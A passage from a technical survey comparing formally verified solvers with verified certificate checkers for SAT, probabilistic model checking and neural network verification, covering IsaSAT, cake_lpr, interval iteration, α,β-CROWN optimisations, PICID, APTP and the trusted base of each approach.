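| Watched literals, a scheme for finding consequences quickly | 8,000 |
| Lists and related data structures | 22,000 |
| Heuristics | 48,000 |
| Setup for generating LLVM code | 16,000 |

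The developers put the whole formalisation at about 200,000 lines, and Isabelle takes nearly two hours to check it.

Three versions of the verified solver ran on the problems from the 2022 SAT Competition, with 5,000 seconds and 7 GB of memory for each problem. The version that used Isabelle's standard code generator solved 40 and ran out of memory on 335. The first LLVM version solved 98. The latest version, which has better heuristics and uses inprocessing to simplify the clauses during the search, solved 166. CreuSAT, the next best verified solver in the test, solved 37.

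Every winner of the SAT Competition since 2013 has used inprocessing, which IsaSAT adopted about ten years later. IsaSAT now removes clauses that a shorter clause makes redundant, but in 2023 it still lacked several other techniques. The developers consider two of these the most important: vivification, which shortens clauses, and probing, which tests the consequences of single guesses. Both fit the existing proof, but variable elimination does not, because the solver must repair its assignment afterwards and the abstract rules have no step for that.

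IsaSAT has nonetheless beaten unverified solvers once, in a race at the 2021 EDA Challenge with a time limit of 200 seconds. The University of Twente (2021) reported this as the first such win for a formally verified solver. IsaSAT came last at the 2022 SAT Competition, where the limit was 5,000 seconds.

### An ordinary solver with a verified checker

The other approach is to verify a checker for the solver's certificates and leave the solver itself unverified. In *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023) describe cake_lpr, a checker whose correctness proof covers its machine code because the CakeML compiler is itself verified. They ran it on certificates from the solver CaDiCaL for 102 UNSAT problems. DRAT-trim timed out on five, and cake_lpr accepted the other 97.

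CaDiCaL can now write LRAT directly, so its proofs no longer need to be converted from DRAT. Lammich, who also works on IsaSAT, used the same Isabelle-to-LLVM method to build a checker that reads the certificate while the solver is still writing it. Lammich tested it on the 151 problems from the 2022 SAT Competition that CaDiCaL proved UNSAT within 5,000 seconds.

| | Lammich's checker | cake_lpr |
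|---|---|---|
| Certificates accepted, out of 151 | 151 | 138 |
| Checker's computing time, relative to the solver's | 6% | 61% |
| Increase in total running time over solving alone | 10% | 43% |
| Checker's memory, relative to the solver's | 80% | 162 times |

The last three rows are averages over the accepted certificates. Six of cake_lpr's 13 failures came from running out of memory, six from its strict reading of the input format, and one from the time limit. Its memory figure overstates how much it needs, since the user has to set aside a fixed amount in advance and the program tends to use all of it. When both read certificates from files, Lammich's checker was slightly faster than lrat-trim, a highly optimised but unverified checker.

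The results for IsaSAT and CaDiCaL are not exactly comparable, because IsaSAT's 166 answers include SAT ones and it ran on an older processor with far less memory. But CaDiCaL produced 151 certified answers on UNSAT instances alone, and IsaSAT's developers acknowledge a large gap between their solver and Kissat, a leading unverified one. A certifying solver is nearly as fast as an ordinary one, while the verified solver is still slower.

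The difference in effort is even larger. Lammich spent about 40 hours on prototypes and 200 on the verified checker, whereas IsaSAT has taken years. Another developer would probably need longer than Lammich, who wrote much of the toolchain, but IsaSAT was built with the same toolchain.

Fleury and Lammich, in *Porting IsaSAT to LLVM (and Inprocessing)*, argue for verified solvers because they work on every input without a separate check, and because current certificate formats cannot represent every technique. Tan and colleagues are more optimistic about the formats, and write that the proof system behind DRAT can compactly express all the techniques in leading solvers. They also tested SaDiCaL, a solver whose reasoning goes beyond that system. It refuted a pigeonhole problem (fitting pigeons into too few holes) in 102 seconds, and preparing and checking the certificate in a format designed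 for its reasoning took another 123 seconds. DRAT could also represent the argument, but the whole process took 6,166 seconds by way of DRAT and LRAT, about 27 times as long in total.

### How the competition made certificates normal

The SAT Competition has checked DRAT certificates since 2014, and an UNSAT answer counts only if its certificate passes. All leading solvers therefore write DRAT, so one checker can check their output. The organisers used cake_lpr to validate the 2020 results.

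The rule also applies to solvers with a correctness proof. The LLVM code that Isabelle generates cannot print anything, so IsaSAT's developers modify it so that it writes DRAT certificates. They do this only to compete, since IsaSAT's correctness theorem does not depend on certificates.

Lammich notes that the simplest part of LRAT, shown in the example above, has been enough for all the top solvers in recent years except in 2023. This part may cover nearly everything useful, but developers also have a strong reason to avoid techniques they cannot log, because an UNSAT result without a certificate earns no credit. VNN-COMP has no such rule and no common certificate format. Marabou's vectors and TorchLean's slopes each need their own checker, and most entrants write no certificates.

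### Interval iteration, verified down to floating point

Probabilistic model checking is closer to neural network verification than SAT solving is, because it calculates with numbers. Its main model is the Markov decision process (MDP). In each state an agent chooses an action, and chance then determines the next state. A typical problem is to find the minimum or maximum probability of reaching a target state over all ways of choosing actions.

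Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, use an example with three states: a start $s$, a target $t$ and a trap $z$ that the system never leaves. From $s$, one action leads to $z$, $s$ or $t$ with probability 1/3 each, and the other leads straight to $t$. Let $p$ be the smallest possible probability of reaching $t$ from $s$. Then

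$$p = \min\left(\frac{0 + p + 1}{3},\ 1\right),$$

so $p = 1/2$. Large models have millions of such equations, and model checkers solve them approximately. The usual method, value iteration, starts with 0, applies the right-hand side repeatedly, and stops when the value hardly changes. It can stop arbitrarily far from the true answer. Interval iteration starts a second sequence from above:

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
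|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.481 | 0.519 |

The true value always lies between the two, and after 13 steps they differ by less than $10^{-6}$.

In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) proved interval iteration correct in Isabelle and refined it to LLVM code, using the same framework as IsaSAT. They first proved the algorithm correct over the real numbers, then replaced these with 64-bit floating-point numbers in a later refinement step that rounds the bounds outwards. Processor instructions do this rounding directly, and the proof doesn't need to estimate the total rounding error.

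Because the bounds are valid after any number of steps, Kohlen and colleagues model the decision to stop as an arbitrary choice, much as the VERAPAK proof models the outputs of its tools. The final theorem guarantees that the LLVM program returns correct lower and upper bounds, but not that the bounds come close together, since rounding could keep them apart.

Kohlen and colleagues built the verified program into mcsta, an existing model checker, and ran it on 49 problems with between a million and 100 million states. On every problem, the bounds came within $10^{-6}$ of each other in under ten minutes. The program ran as fast as mcsta's two unverified versions, one in C# and one in C. Earlier verified programs for MDPs used exact arithmetic and could not match the performance of floating-point tools.

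These times cover only the iteration. Mcsta builds the model and prepares it with unverified code. The preparation merges groups of states that the agent can stay in forever, because the upper sequence could otherwise stay above the true value.

### Certificates for the same models

In the same year, Chatterjee and colleagues instead checked certificates that the solver produced. Maximilian Schäffeler worked on both projects. To certify an upper bound, the solver gives one number for each state, and the checker applies the right-hand side of the equations to these numbers once. If no number increases, they are all valid upper bounds.

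In the example, the claim $p \le 0.51$ passes because $(0 + 0.51 + 1)/3$ is about 0.503, which is below 0.51. The false claim $p \le 0.49$ fails because the same calculation gives about 0.497, which is above 0.49. The checker needs only one step, even if the solver took thousands. The method works because the true probabilities are the smallest solution of the equations and, by the Knaster-Tarski theorem, no set of numbers that passes the test can be lower than that solution.

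Lower bounds also require a rank for each state, which limits the state's distance from the target. Suppose a certificate claims a lower bound of 1 for all three states. One step returns 1 for each of them, including the trap $z$, which only leads to itself, so a checker that tested only for decreases would accept the false claim $p \ge 1$. With ranks, the rank of $z$ must be at least one more than itself, which only infinity satisfies. The checker requires states with infinite rank to have a lower bound of 0, and with that value for $z$, it accepts no lower bound on $p$ above $1/2$.

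Kohlen and colleagues had considered a certificate of this kind, but it would have needed a proof that the preparation step was done correctly. The ranks make that proof unnecessary, so the certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues work for any finite MDP.

Rounding caused more trouble. With ordinary rounding, interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, because the solver's final numbers lie very close to the exact solution, where an error in the last digit can turn a tiny decrease into an increase. The best variant rounded in a safe direction and mixed 5% of each old value into the new one, which slows the iteration slightly but leaves room for rounding errors.

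The team added certificates to the model checker Storm and used Isabelle to generate a checker that computes with exact fractions. The table compares the two projects.

| | Verified interval iteration | Certificates with a verified checker |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | 49, with $10^6$ to $10^8$ states | 447, of which Storm solved and certified 396 |
| Extra time for the solver | none of note | up to 2 times as long with exact arithmetic, typically 1.5 to 4 times with interval iteration |
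| Extra time for verified checking | none | roughly doubles the total with the exact method |
| Practical size | all problems finished | usually times out above $10^7$ states |
| Questions covered | reachability | reachability and expected rewards |

The projects used different tools, problems and machines, and Kohlen and colleagues timed only one stage, while Chatterjee and colleagues timed the whole process. Even so, the verified program was faster, the reverse of the result for SAT. Interval iteration is a short algorithm with few heuristics, so proving an efficient version correct was feasible. A checker must read the entire model and calculate with every state, and reading the files takes much of its time. A better file format and directed rounding would probably narrow the gap.

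The certificates are more flexible because the same checker accepts results from both interval iteration and policy iteration, which is an exact method. The checker also helped the developers find bugs in their new code. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certification to questions that combine several long-term goals.

### Which findings carry over to neural networks

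The 6% overhead of checking SAT certificates does not carry over to neural network verification. A learned clause is a short list of integers that the solver already has, and each step is exactly right or wrong. Marabou's certificates consist of numerical vectors, and checking them exactly in Imandra took longer than solving.

Rounding also causes problems in neural network verification. Marabou's C++ checker rejected some leaves that had no solution, just as Storm's checker rejected certificates for bounds that were probably correct or very nearly correct. The same remedy may work here. A solver could keep searching until a leaf's maximum is below some small negative number, not just below zero, so that a rounding error would not invalidate the vector.

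Interval iteration and IBP both compute lower and upper bounds from weighted sums. Kohlen and colleagues expect their framework to suit other iterative methods of this kind. One obstacle to using it for IBP is that it allows only non-negative numbers. This is enough for probabilities, but neural network weights are often negative. With negative numbers, the product of two lower bounds may not be a lower bound. For example, $-2$ is a lower bound for 1, but $(-2) \times (-2) = 4$ is not a lower bound for $1 \times 1$.

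For most layers of a ReLU network there seems to be a way round this. After a ReLU, the bounds $l$ and $u$ are at least zero, so the next layer's lower bound is a difference of two non-negative sums (leaving out the constants):

$$l' = W^+ l - |W^-|\, u.$$

The program would round the first sum down, the second up and the difference down. The framework already supports subtraction between the two kinds of bound. The framework would need an extension for negative results, but the next ReLU turns those into zero. Such a program could be the efficient, proved one that the Isabelle network theories lack, though no one appears to have built it.

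The speed would be harder to match. Kohlen and colleagues rely on rounding instructions in CPUs, whereas the fastest network verifiers multiply large matrices on GPUs, using library routines that generally round to the nearest representable number. A verified GPU program would also need a formal model of the GPU, which the LLVM proof does not include.

The precision results from probabilistic model checking apply only partly to neural networks. Each step of interval iteration averages its inputs, so it never enlarges an error, and the final gap between the bounds limits the total effect of rounding. A network layer, however, can enlarge errors, and IBP's bounds need not converge without splitting. Outward rounding might therefore leave the bounds too wide to decide the query.

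IsaSAT is the better guide to how much work it would take to prove a complete network verifier correct. Like a SAT solver, α,β-CROWN owes much of its speed to heuristics and optimised data structures, and verifying these made up most of IsaSAT's proof. The mcsta project avoided this work by replacing one component of an existing tool with a verified one. The equivalent for networks would be a verified bounding routine inside an unverified branch-and-bound search, but the search would still need a proof or a check that its cases cover every input.

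Parallel checking should carry over well to neural network certificates. Tan and colleagues split a SAT certificate with 20 million added clauses into 5,226 parts. Checking it took 3,872 seconds on one thread and 60 seconds on 128. The leaves of a network certificate are also largely independent once the checker knows their bounds. With a similar speed-up, the CORA certificates that might each take nearly three days to check in Imandra would take about an hour.

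## Solver optimisations and the work of keeping up with them

Like SAT solvers, neural network verifiers change quickly. The developers of α,β-CROWN published a way to build case splits into bound propagation in 2021, cutting planes in 2022, a second kind of cutting plane in 2024 and a way to shrink subproblems in 2025. Some of these techniques add almost nothing to a certificate or proof, others need new rules, and a few involve steps that no published checker seems to cover.

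### Optimised slopes

For the lower line $\alpha z$ on an undecided ReLU, CROWN picks the slope by a simple heuristic, and α-CROWN searches for a better one. The search needs no proof, because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound. To see this, take the two lower sides of the triangle relaxation, $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$. Multiply the first by $1 - \alpha$ and the second by $\alpha$, then add them:

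$$h \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha z \;=\; \alpha z.$$

Both multipliers are non-negative exactly when $0 \le \alpha \le 1$.

The argument extends to a whole network. The verifier works backwards from the output and replaces each undecided neuron by one of its lines, the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. The result is a function $L(x, \alpha)$ that is linear in $x$ and never exceeds the true output, whatever the slopes. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, write the optimiser's task as

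$$\max_{\alpha \in [0,1]^k}\ \min_{x \in X}\ L(x, \alpha).$$

This problem is not convex, so gradient steps may miss the best slopes. Missing them only makes the bound looser. One theorem covers every choice of slopes, so the certificate only has to record the final ones.

Suppose the query about the small network asks whether $y$ can be $-0.5$ or less. The lower bound is $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)x$, whose minimum on $[-1, 1]$ is $-|\alpha_1 - \alpha_2|$. Slopes of 1 and 0 give $-1$, which is too low to decide the query. If each gradient step moves both slopes by 0.1, they reach 0.7 and 0.3 after three steps. The minimum is then $-0.4$, which is above $-0.5$, so the answer is UNSAT. The checker confirms that 0.7 and 0.3 lie between 0 and 1 and computes the bound once. It would reject a slope of 1.2, because at $z = 1$ that line lies above the ReLU.

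A formally verified verifier can use the same theorem. It can call an unproved optimiser, force the returned slopes into the allowed range, and compute the final bound with proved code.

The list of slopes can still be long. Computing each undecided neuron's own bounds also requires a backward pass, and if every pass has separate slopes, 1,000 undecided neurons could require about a million slopes.

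### Multipliers for splits

Splitting on a neuron adds a condition such as $z \ge 0$, which bound propagation over a box cannot use directly. β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier. On a leaf where $z \ge 0$, any $\beta \ge 0$ gives

$$y \;\ge\; y - \beta z,$$

and the verifier can then minimise the right-hand side over the whole input box. For a leaf with $z \le 0$, it adds $\beta z$ instead.

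On the leaf of the small network where the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, $y = x$. The lower bound on $y$ over the full box is $-1$, although $x$ is never negative on this leaf. Subtracting $\beta z_1 = \beta x$ from $y$ leaves $(1 - \beta)x$, and setting $\beta = 1$ raises the bound to 0. The verifier could have cut the box at $x = 0$ instead, but in deeper layers a split rarely matches a cut through the input box.

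According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the multipliers mean that the verifier doesn't have to solve a linear program at every leaf. They need no more proof than the slopes do, since one lemma covers all non-negative values. The certificate gets one more number per split. Adding the multiplier to the certificates in *TORCHLEAN* looks like a small extension. Their existing β field holds a neuron's phase (active, inactive or undecided), not this multiplier.

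### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every violating input satisfies but some false solutions of the relaxation don't. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtain such inequalities from cases that the verifier has already refuted. Their method, BICCOS, is now part of α,β-CROWN. Give each undecided neuron an indicator $a_i$, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The relaxation also allows values in between. If the verifier has refuted the case where the neurons in $P$ are active and those in $N$ are inactive, then

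$$\sum_{i \in P} a_i - \sum_{i \in N} a_i \;\le\; |P| - 1$$

holds everywhere else in the search.

For the original question about the small network, whether $y$ can reach 1.5, the case with both neurons active is impossible because $y$ would be $x - x = 0$. This gives the cut $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$. The relaxation already contains $h_1 \le a_1$ and $h_2 \le a_2$, so $y \le a_1 + a_2 \le 1$, and the query is UNSAT without further splits. (The triangle relaxation also proves this, so the cut is not essential here.)

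The multipliers for cuts are as harmless as those for splits, but the cuts themselves need evidence. If a faulty solver supplied $a_1 + a_2 \le 0.5$, the same sum would appear to prove that $y$ never exceeds 0.5. The certificate must record which refuted case each cut comes from and order the cuts so that no refutation depends on a cut derived from it. BICCOS can strengthen a cut by leaving out neurons that did not matter, and the shorter cut then needs its own refutation. GCP-CROWN, the 2022 method, takes its cuts from an external solver, and a certificate would need that solver's derivation of each one.

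Combining cuts with splits also exposed a gap in GCP-CROWN's bounding formula, which did not allow for indicators that branch and bound had already fixed to 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues noted that this could lead to incorrect results and proved an extended theorem for their method. A machine-checked proof of the combined program would presumably have failed until someone corrected the formula. A checker that only adds up inequalities would not have needed the new theorem, because a fixed indicator is a variable with tighter bounds.

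### Outside solvers, preprocessing and GPUs

When a linear program has no solution, the solver can normally return a Farkas vector, so these calls cause little difficulty. Mixed integer linear programming (MILP) is harder because it keeps the indicators at exactly 0 or 1, and the solver runs its own branch and bound with its own cuts. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses MILP on some smaller networks. Commercial MILP solvers such as Gurobi generally don't export a checkable record of the search, so a certifying verifier must avoid these calls or leave that part unproved.

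Preprocessing mostly consists of short, direct calculations, such as computing initial bounds and removing neurons whose phase is known. A checker could repeat many of these steps instead of reading a justification for them, but nobody seems to have done this for Marabou. PICID, the newest verifier based on Marabou, returned 246 UNSAT answers on a benchmark of text classifiers, and 46 of them had no certificate because preprocessing alone had solved the query.

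Running the search in 32-bit arithmetic on a GPU doesn't require anything extra in the certificate. Rounding may change which slope the optimiser returns, but any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so only the checker's arithmetic has to be right. However, an exact checker on an ordinary processor cannot match the GPU's speed. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. If a formally verified verifier took its final bounds from the GPU, it would need a proof about the GPU code itself.

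### Clause learning

Clause learning, the core of modern SAT solvers, also works for verifying neural networks. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, a verifier built around it. NeuralSAT treats each neuron's phase as a Boolean variable, learns a clause whenever its bounds rule out a combination of phases, and sometimes restarts the search while keeping the learned clauses. On a hard benchmark, clause learning and restarts together increased the number of solved problems by 53%.

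Each clause needs its own evidence, since a false clause could make the solver skip cases that contain a violating input. Isac and colleagues solved this problem in PICID, which joins Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL and derives each clause from the Farkas vector. Suppose the solver has set the first neuron of the small network to active and the second to inactive, and refutes the leaf with $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. The sum $h_1 + h_2 - y$ uses the upper bounds $h_1 \le 1$ and $h_2 \le 0$ and the lower bound $y \ge 1.5$. Only $h_2 \le 0$ came from a split, so the clause is "the second neuron is active". The solver can then skip every case in which the second neuron is inactive, whether or not the first is active.

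The certificates therefore help to speed up the search. On queries that all the tested configurations solved, PICID found UNSAT answers 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that writes the same kind of certificate. PICID translates its vectors and CaDiCaL's LRAT steps into Alethe, a standard proof format for SMT solvers, so that Carcara, an existing checker with exact arithmetic, can read the result. Carcara has not been proved correct, but Isabelle can reconstruct Alethe proofs.

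Over 99% of the certificates that Carcara finished checking were valid. One exception came from a query about a control system, which PICID answered UNSAT although Marabou had found it SAT. PICID's certificate contained "holes", steps that it had marked as unproved because the vectors failed an internal test. The holes showed which parts of the search might be wrong. Carcara rejected the certificates for two other queries.

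### Certificates that leave out the bounds

NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN did not originally write certificates. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) modified both to do so. Its format, APTP (activation pattern tree proofs), records only the tree of neuron splits, without slopes, multipliers or vectors. For each leaf, the checker builds an exact MILP problem and uses Gurobi to confirm that it has no solution.

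The checker has about 800 lines of Python, compared with about 20,000 for each verifier. Its algorithm has a pen-and-paper correctness argument, which depends on Gurobi's answers being correct. The certificate is a set of hints for a second solver. Even a certificate with no splits would pass if Gurobi could settle the entire query alone.

The main test in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* used 400 UNSAT queries and allowed 1,000 seconds for each. NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363, and Marabou with its own checker completed 70. These totals depend on the speed of both the solver and the checker, so they do not show that Marabou's certificates are slower to check. Two optimisations contributed much of the new checker's success. The checker fixes as many neurons as it can before it starts on the leaves, and after refuting a leaf it tries to refute the parent directly,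 which can make checking the sibling unnecessary.

α,β-CROWN's trees had 230 leaves on average, with 414 neurons still undecided in the MILP problems, while NeuralSAT's had 95 leaves and 601 undecided neurons. The same checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the certificates from four configurations of the two tools. The certificate format works across tools because it includes nothing about how a tool computes its bounds. But it cannot express splits of the input box, which verifiers often use on networks with few inputs.

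### Does checking cost less than solving?

The case of the slopes suggests that, as a rule of thumb, a certificate saves work when the solver found the bound by search or optimisation, because the checker can skip that step. A bound computed in one pass takes the checker about as much work as it took the solver, so a certificate saves little.

The first half clearly holds for IBP, because confirming the intervals means repeating the same weight multiplications. The part about optimisation holds too. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that optimising slopes takes $T$ full backward passes for $T$ gradient steps. The checker needs only one pass with the final slopes.

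Skipping the search saves the checker less work than the rule suggests. A tree of two-way splits with $n$ leaves has $n - 1$ inner nodes. The checker can skip the solver's failed attempts at the inner nodes, but it still has to refute every leaf. If each node takes one pass, the checker saves just under half the work. If the solver also takes $T$ gradient steps at each node, it needs $(2n - 1)T$ passes against the checker's $n$, so most of the saving comes from skipping the optimisation. The checker would also avoid repeating discarded trial splits and failed searches for counterexamples.

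Isac and colleagues tested this by running PICID and NeuralSAT on ordinary processors and checking the certificates. The table gives mean times for UNSAT queries that every method in the comparison solved.

| Verifier and benchmark | Solving | Checking | Checking ÷ solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICID, ACAS Xu | 226.5 s | 113.7 s | 0.50 |
| PICID, control systems | 64.0 s | 27.0 s | 0.42 |
| PICID, text classifiers | 18.7 s | 10.5 s | 0.56 |
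| PICID, handwritten digits | 75.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.04 |
| NeuralSAT, ACAS Xu | 48.7 s | 730.6 s | 15.0 |

PICID's certificates contain the multipliers, and checking them took at most about half as long as solving. NeuralSAT's certificates contain only the splits, so the checker had to solve an optimisation problem at each leaf, and checking took 15 times as long as solving. NeuralSAT solved the ACAS Xu queries over four times as fast as PICID, but the user would have waited 779 seconds for a checked answer from NeuralSAT and 340 seconds from PICID.

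The comparison may be unfair to NeuralSAT. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and Duong and colleagues excluded them from their test because verifiers can solve them without splitting neurons. NeuralSAT also solved 135 of these queries as UNSAT, while PICID without parallel search solved 95, but only 58 of NeuralSAT's certificates passed. The others were missing or made the checker run out of time or memory.

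Exact arithmetic is probably not the main reason the Imandra checker took over four times as long as the solver. Carcara also uses exact arithmetic, yet in the PICID tests it was faster than the solver on all four benchmarks. However, the Imandra and PICID tests used different networks, and PICID's certificates were minimised.

### What a change to the solver requires

Some changes don't affect the certificate format. LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, is a C++ rewrite of α-CROWN, which previously existed only in Python. Luna often finds tighter bounds than auto_LiRPA in less time, but both programs search for the same kind of slopes, so the same checker could work for both. A formally verified verifier, however, would need a new proof for the new code. The proof would have to show, for example, that where several paths through a network meet, the code waits for the contributions from all of them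 and counts each constant only once, since an error there could make the bounds wrong.

Other changes, such as a new activation function or a new source of cuts, add a rule to the checker and a lemma to its proof. In 2025 α,β-CROWN gained Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that the bounds already exclude. The developers report in Kaulen et al. that it more than halved the running time on one kind of control problem. A certificate would have to record the bound that justifies each removal.

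The largest changes replace the structure of the argument. A solver with clause learning doesn't work through a plain tree of cases, so a proof by induction on such a tree no longer applies.

| Change | Certificates with bounds | Formally verified verifier |
|---|---|---|
| New heuristic for choosing splits | no change | no change if the proof allows any choice |
| Luna's rewrite of α-CROWN | no change | new proof of the code |
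| Split multipliers | one number per split and one lemma | one lemma and new bounding code |
| BICCOS cuts | a rule for deriving cuts | new theorem about the bounding formula |
| Clip-and-Verify | a rule for removing part of a subproblem | new proof of the search loop |
| Clause learning | clauses in place of the tree | new proof of the search loop |

APTP would avoid most of the entries in the middle column because it records only the splits, but its checking is slower and relies on Gurobi. Recording more detail speeds up checking but ties the format more closely to the solver's methods.

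The tools' histories fit this pattern. Since it first wrote certificates in 2022, Marabou has gained certificate minimisation and, through PICID, clause learning. The Imandra checker does not cover clause learning, but Carcara, an existing checker, could check PICID's output. NeuralSAT also changed quickly. Its developers acknowledge on the project page, *NeuralSAT*, that bugs made some of its answers unsound at VNN-COMP 2023, and report that they have fixed them. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) then extended the design with stabilisation, which tries to fix a neuron's phase by tightening its bounds instead of splitting. APTP needed no new rule for this because its checker independently determines which neurons have a fixed phase.

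### Is proving a mature verifier correct infeasible?

Komendantskaya, one of the developers of the Imandra checker, argues that directly verifying a mature verifier is close to infeasible because such a verifier is a large, complex library for several platforms. Cordeiro and colleagues also call such verification "commonly intractable". Neither work estimates the effort.

Earlier projects give a rough idea of how much work the proof takes. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that the proof of the CompCert compiler took six person-years and 100,000 lines of Rocq, eight times the length of the compiler. The operating system kernel seL4 took 22 person-years. At CompCert's ratio, a 20,000-line verifier would need 160,000 lines of proof. IsaSAT's development has 200,000 lines, so size alone doesn't make the task infeasible.

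Besides its own 20,000 lines, α,β-CROWN depends on PyTorch, GPU libraries and Gurobi, whose source code is not public. Outsiders cannot prove Gurobi correct, so their proof of α,β-CROWN would have to assume that Gurobi is correct or cover a version without it. Isac and colleagues mention only one complete verifier with a full proof, Rocq-NN-Roll, which was written and proved in Rocq in 2026. They report that it handles networks of only a few neurons.

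AI systems can now take over some of this work. Tu and colleagues built AutoRocq, an agent that proposes proof steps, looks up existing lemmas and revises its attempts when Rocq returns errors. It proved 30.9% of a set of lemmas from program verification tasks. One proof took under three minutes and 59 attempted steps, 48 of which failed. Rocq checks the finished proof, so the user doesn't have to trust the agent.

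Most of these lemmas came from small benchmark programs. AutoRocq also proved 12 lemmas about whether memory-management functions in the Linux kernel behave as specified.

The soundness of a network verifier is a larger theorem. It requires a definition of every network operation and a proof that the computed bounds hold for it, and someone has to state the definitions and claims correctly before an agent can prove anything. AutoRocq's results show that AI can reduce the labour of writing proofs, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so for verifier soundness.

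The claim of near-infeasibility now looks too strong for a new verifier written in a language that suits proof tools. It still seems right for α,β-CROWN as it stands, mainly because it depends on closed and GPU code. AI also speeds up changes to solvers, and a proof of a solver has to be updated to match. Ladner and colleagues list slope optimisation, MILP solving and a new GPU search among the techniques in vibecheck, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months. A proof of the whole program would need revision after many such changes, whereas a checker would need a new lemma only when the solver used a new kind of inference. An AI system could write that lemma too, and for slopes its core is the two-line sum at the start of this section.

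## What each route still has to trust

A proof or a checker supports only part of a claim such as "this aircraft's network never advises 'clear of conflict' in a head-on encounter". Someone has to write the property down, export the network to a file and turn both into a query. One program answers the query, and another program, usually on different hardware, runs the network in the aircraft. A mistake at any of these steps can make the claim false even if the UNSAT answer is correct.

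The table shows the status of each of these steps for Marabou's C++ checker, the Imandra checker and the Dafny certifier. "Trusted" means that no proof or check covers the step.

| Step | Unverified checker (C++) | Verified checker (Imandra) | Verified verifier (Dafny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property as written | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Network file and its parser | trusted | trusted | trusted |
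| Translation into a query | trusted, including preprocessing and starting bounds | trusted, including preprocessing and starting bounds | proved, given the network's weights and scores |
| Number model (the network computes with real numbers) | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Checker or verifier | all of its code, including its rounding | its theorem and definitions | its theorem, definitions and axioms |
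| Proof assistant | not used | Imandra | Dafny and its solver, Z3 |
| Compiler and runtime of the checker or verifier | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Software and hardware that run the network | trusted | trusted | trusted |

The columns differ in only three of the eight rows. The Dafny certifier requires less trust in the translation because its proof starts from the weight matrices, whereas the Imandra proof starts from equations and bounds that Marabou has prepared.

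### What the property leaves out

A proof assistant cannot check whether a property is the one its author needed. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated data to choose doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, then verified it. Their property covers patients aged 18 to 89 with a temperature between 36.5 and 40 °C, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a patient at 36.4 °C, which is a normal temperature.

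A property can also hold vacuously, because no input satisfies its conditions. If a user swaps the limits of one input, so that it must be at least 1 and at most −1, UNSAT is the right answer on every route. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, counts theorem statements as part of the trusted base because a vacuous or misstated theorem still passes the kernel's check. One safeguard is to remove the condition on the outputs and confirm that the query becomes SAT.

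Engineers write properties in units such as degrees or metres, but networks usually take rescaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. If the deployed program rescales its measurements differently from the query, the proof covers the wrong inputs.

### A query with a defined meaning

Most verifiers read the property from a file in VNN-LIB, the query language of the annual competition. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists what version 1.0 left undefined. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. Users could not choose between real and floating-point numbers. It also had no rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem, so nobody could prove that a solver had answered the right problem.

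In version 2.0, the original question about the small network looks like this, after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
```

The query now means exactly that there is an input X for which all three assertions hold when Y is the network's output. The word `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function on the real numbers, and by using it the query's author accepts that the answer may not hold when the network runs. With `float32` instead, the query would be about 32-bit arithmetic, and most current solvers could not soundly answer it.

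Roy and colleagues wrote the whole VNN-LIB standard in the proof assistant Agda, which checks that its grammar, types and meaning fit together. This gives developers a formal definition to prove their tools correct against, though it does not itself verify any solver. A checker's theorem could then be about a VNN-LIB query instead of Marabou's equations, so the proof would cover most of the translation step.

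The network file remains a problem because ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any file format must supply, including the function that each model computes. Someone still has to provide everything on that list for each version of ONNX. A working group began to define a subset of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release date by 2026. TorchLean's shared graph avoids the problem only for networks written in Lean.

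### A verifier's answer as an axiom

Some claims are about a whole system and need a proof assistant as well as a network verifier. In the main example of Daggitt and colleagues, a network steers a car in a crosswind, using its current and previous sensor readings, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The car never leaves the road, given limits on the wind and the sensor error, if the network $f$ satisfies

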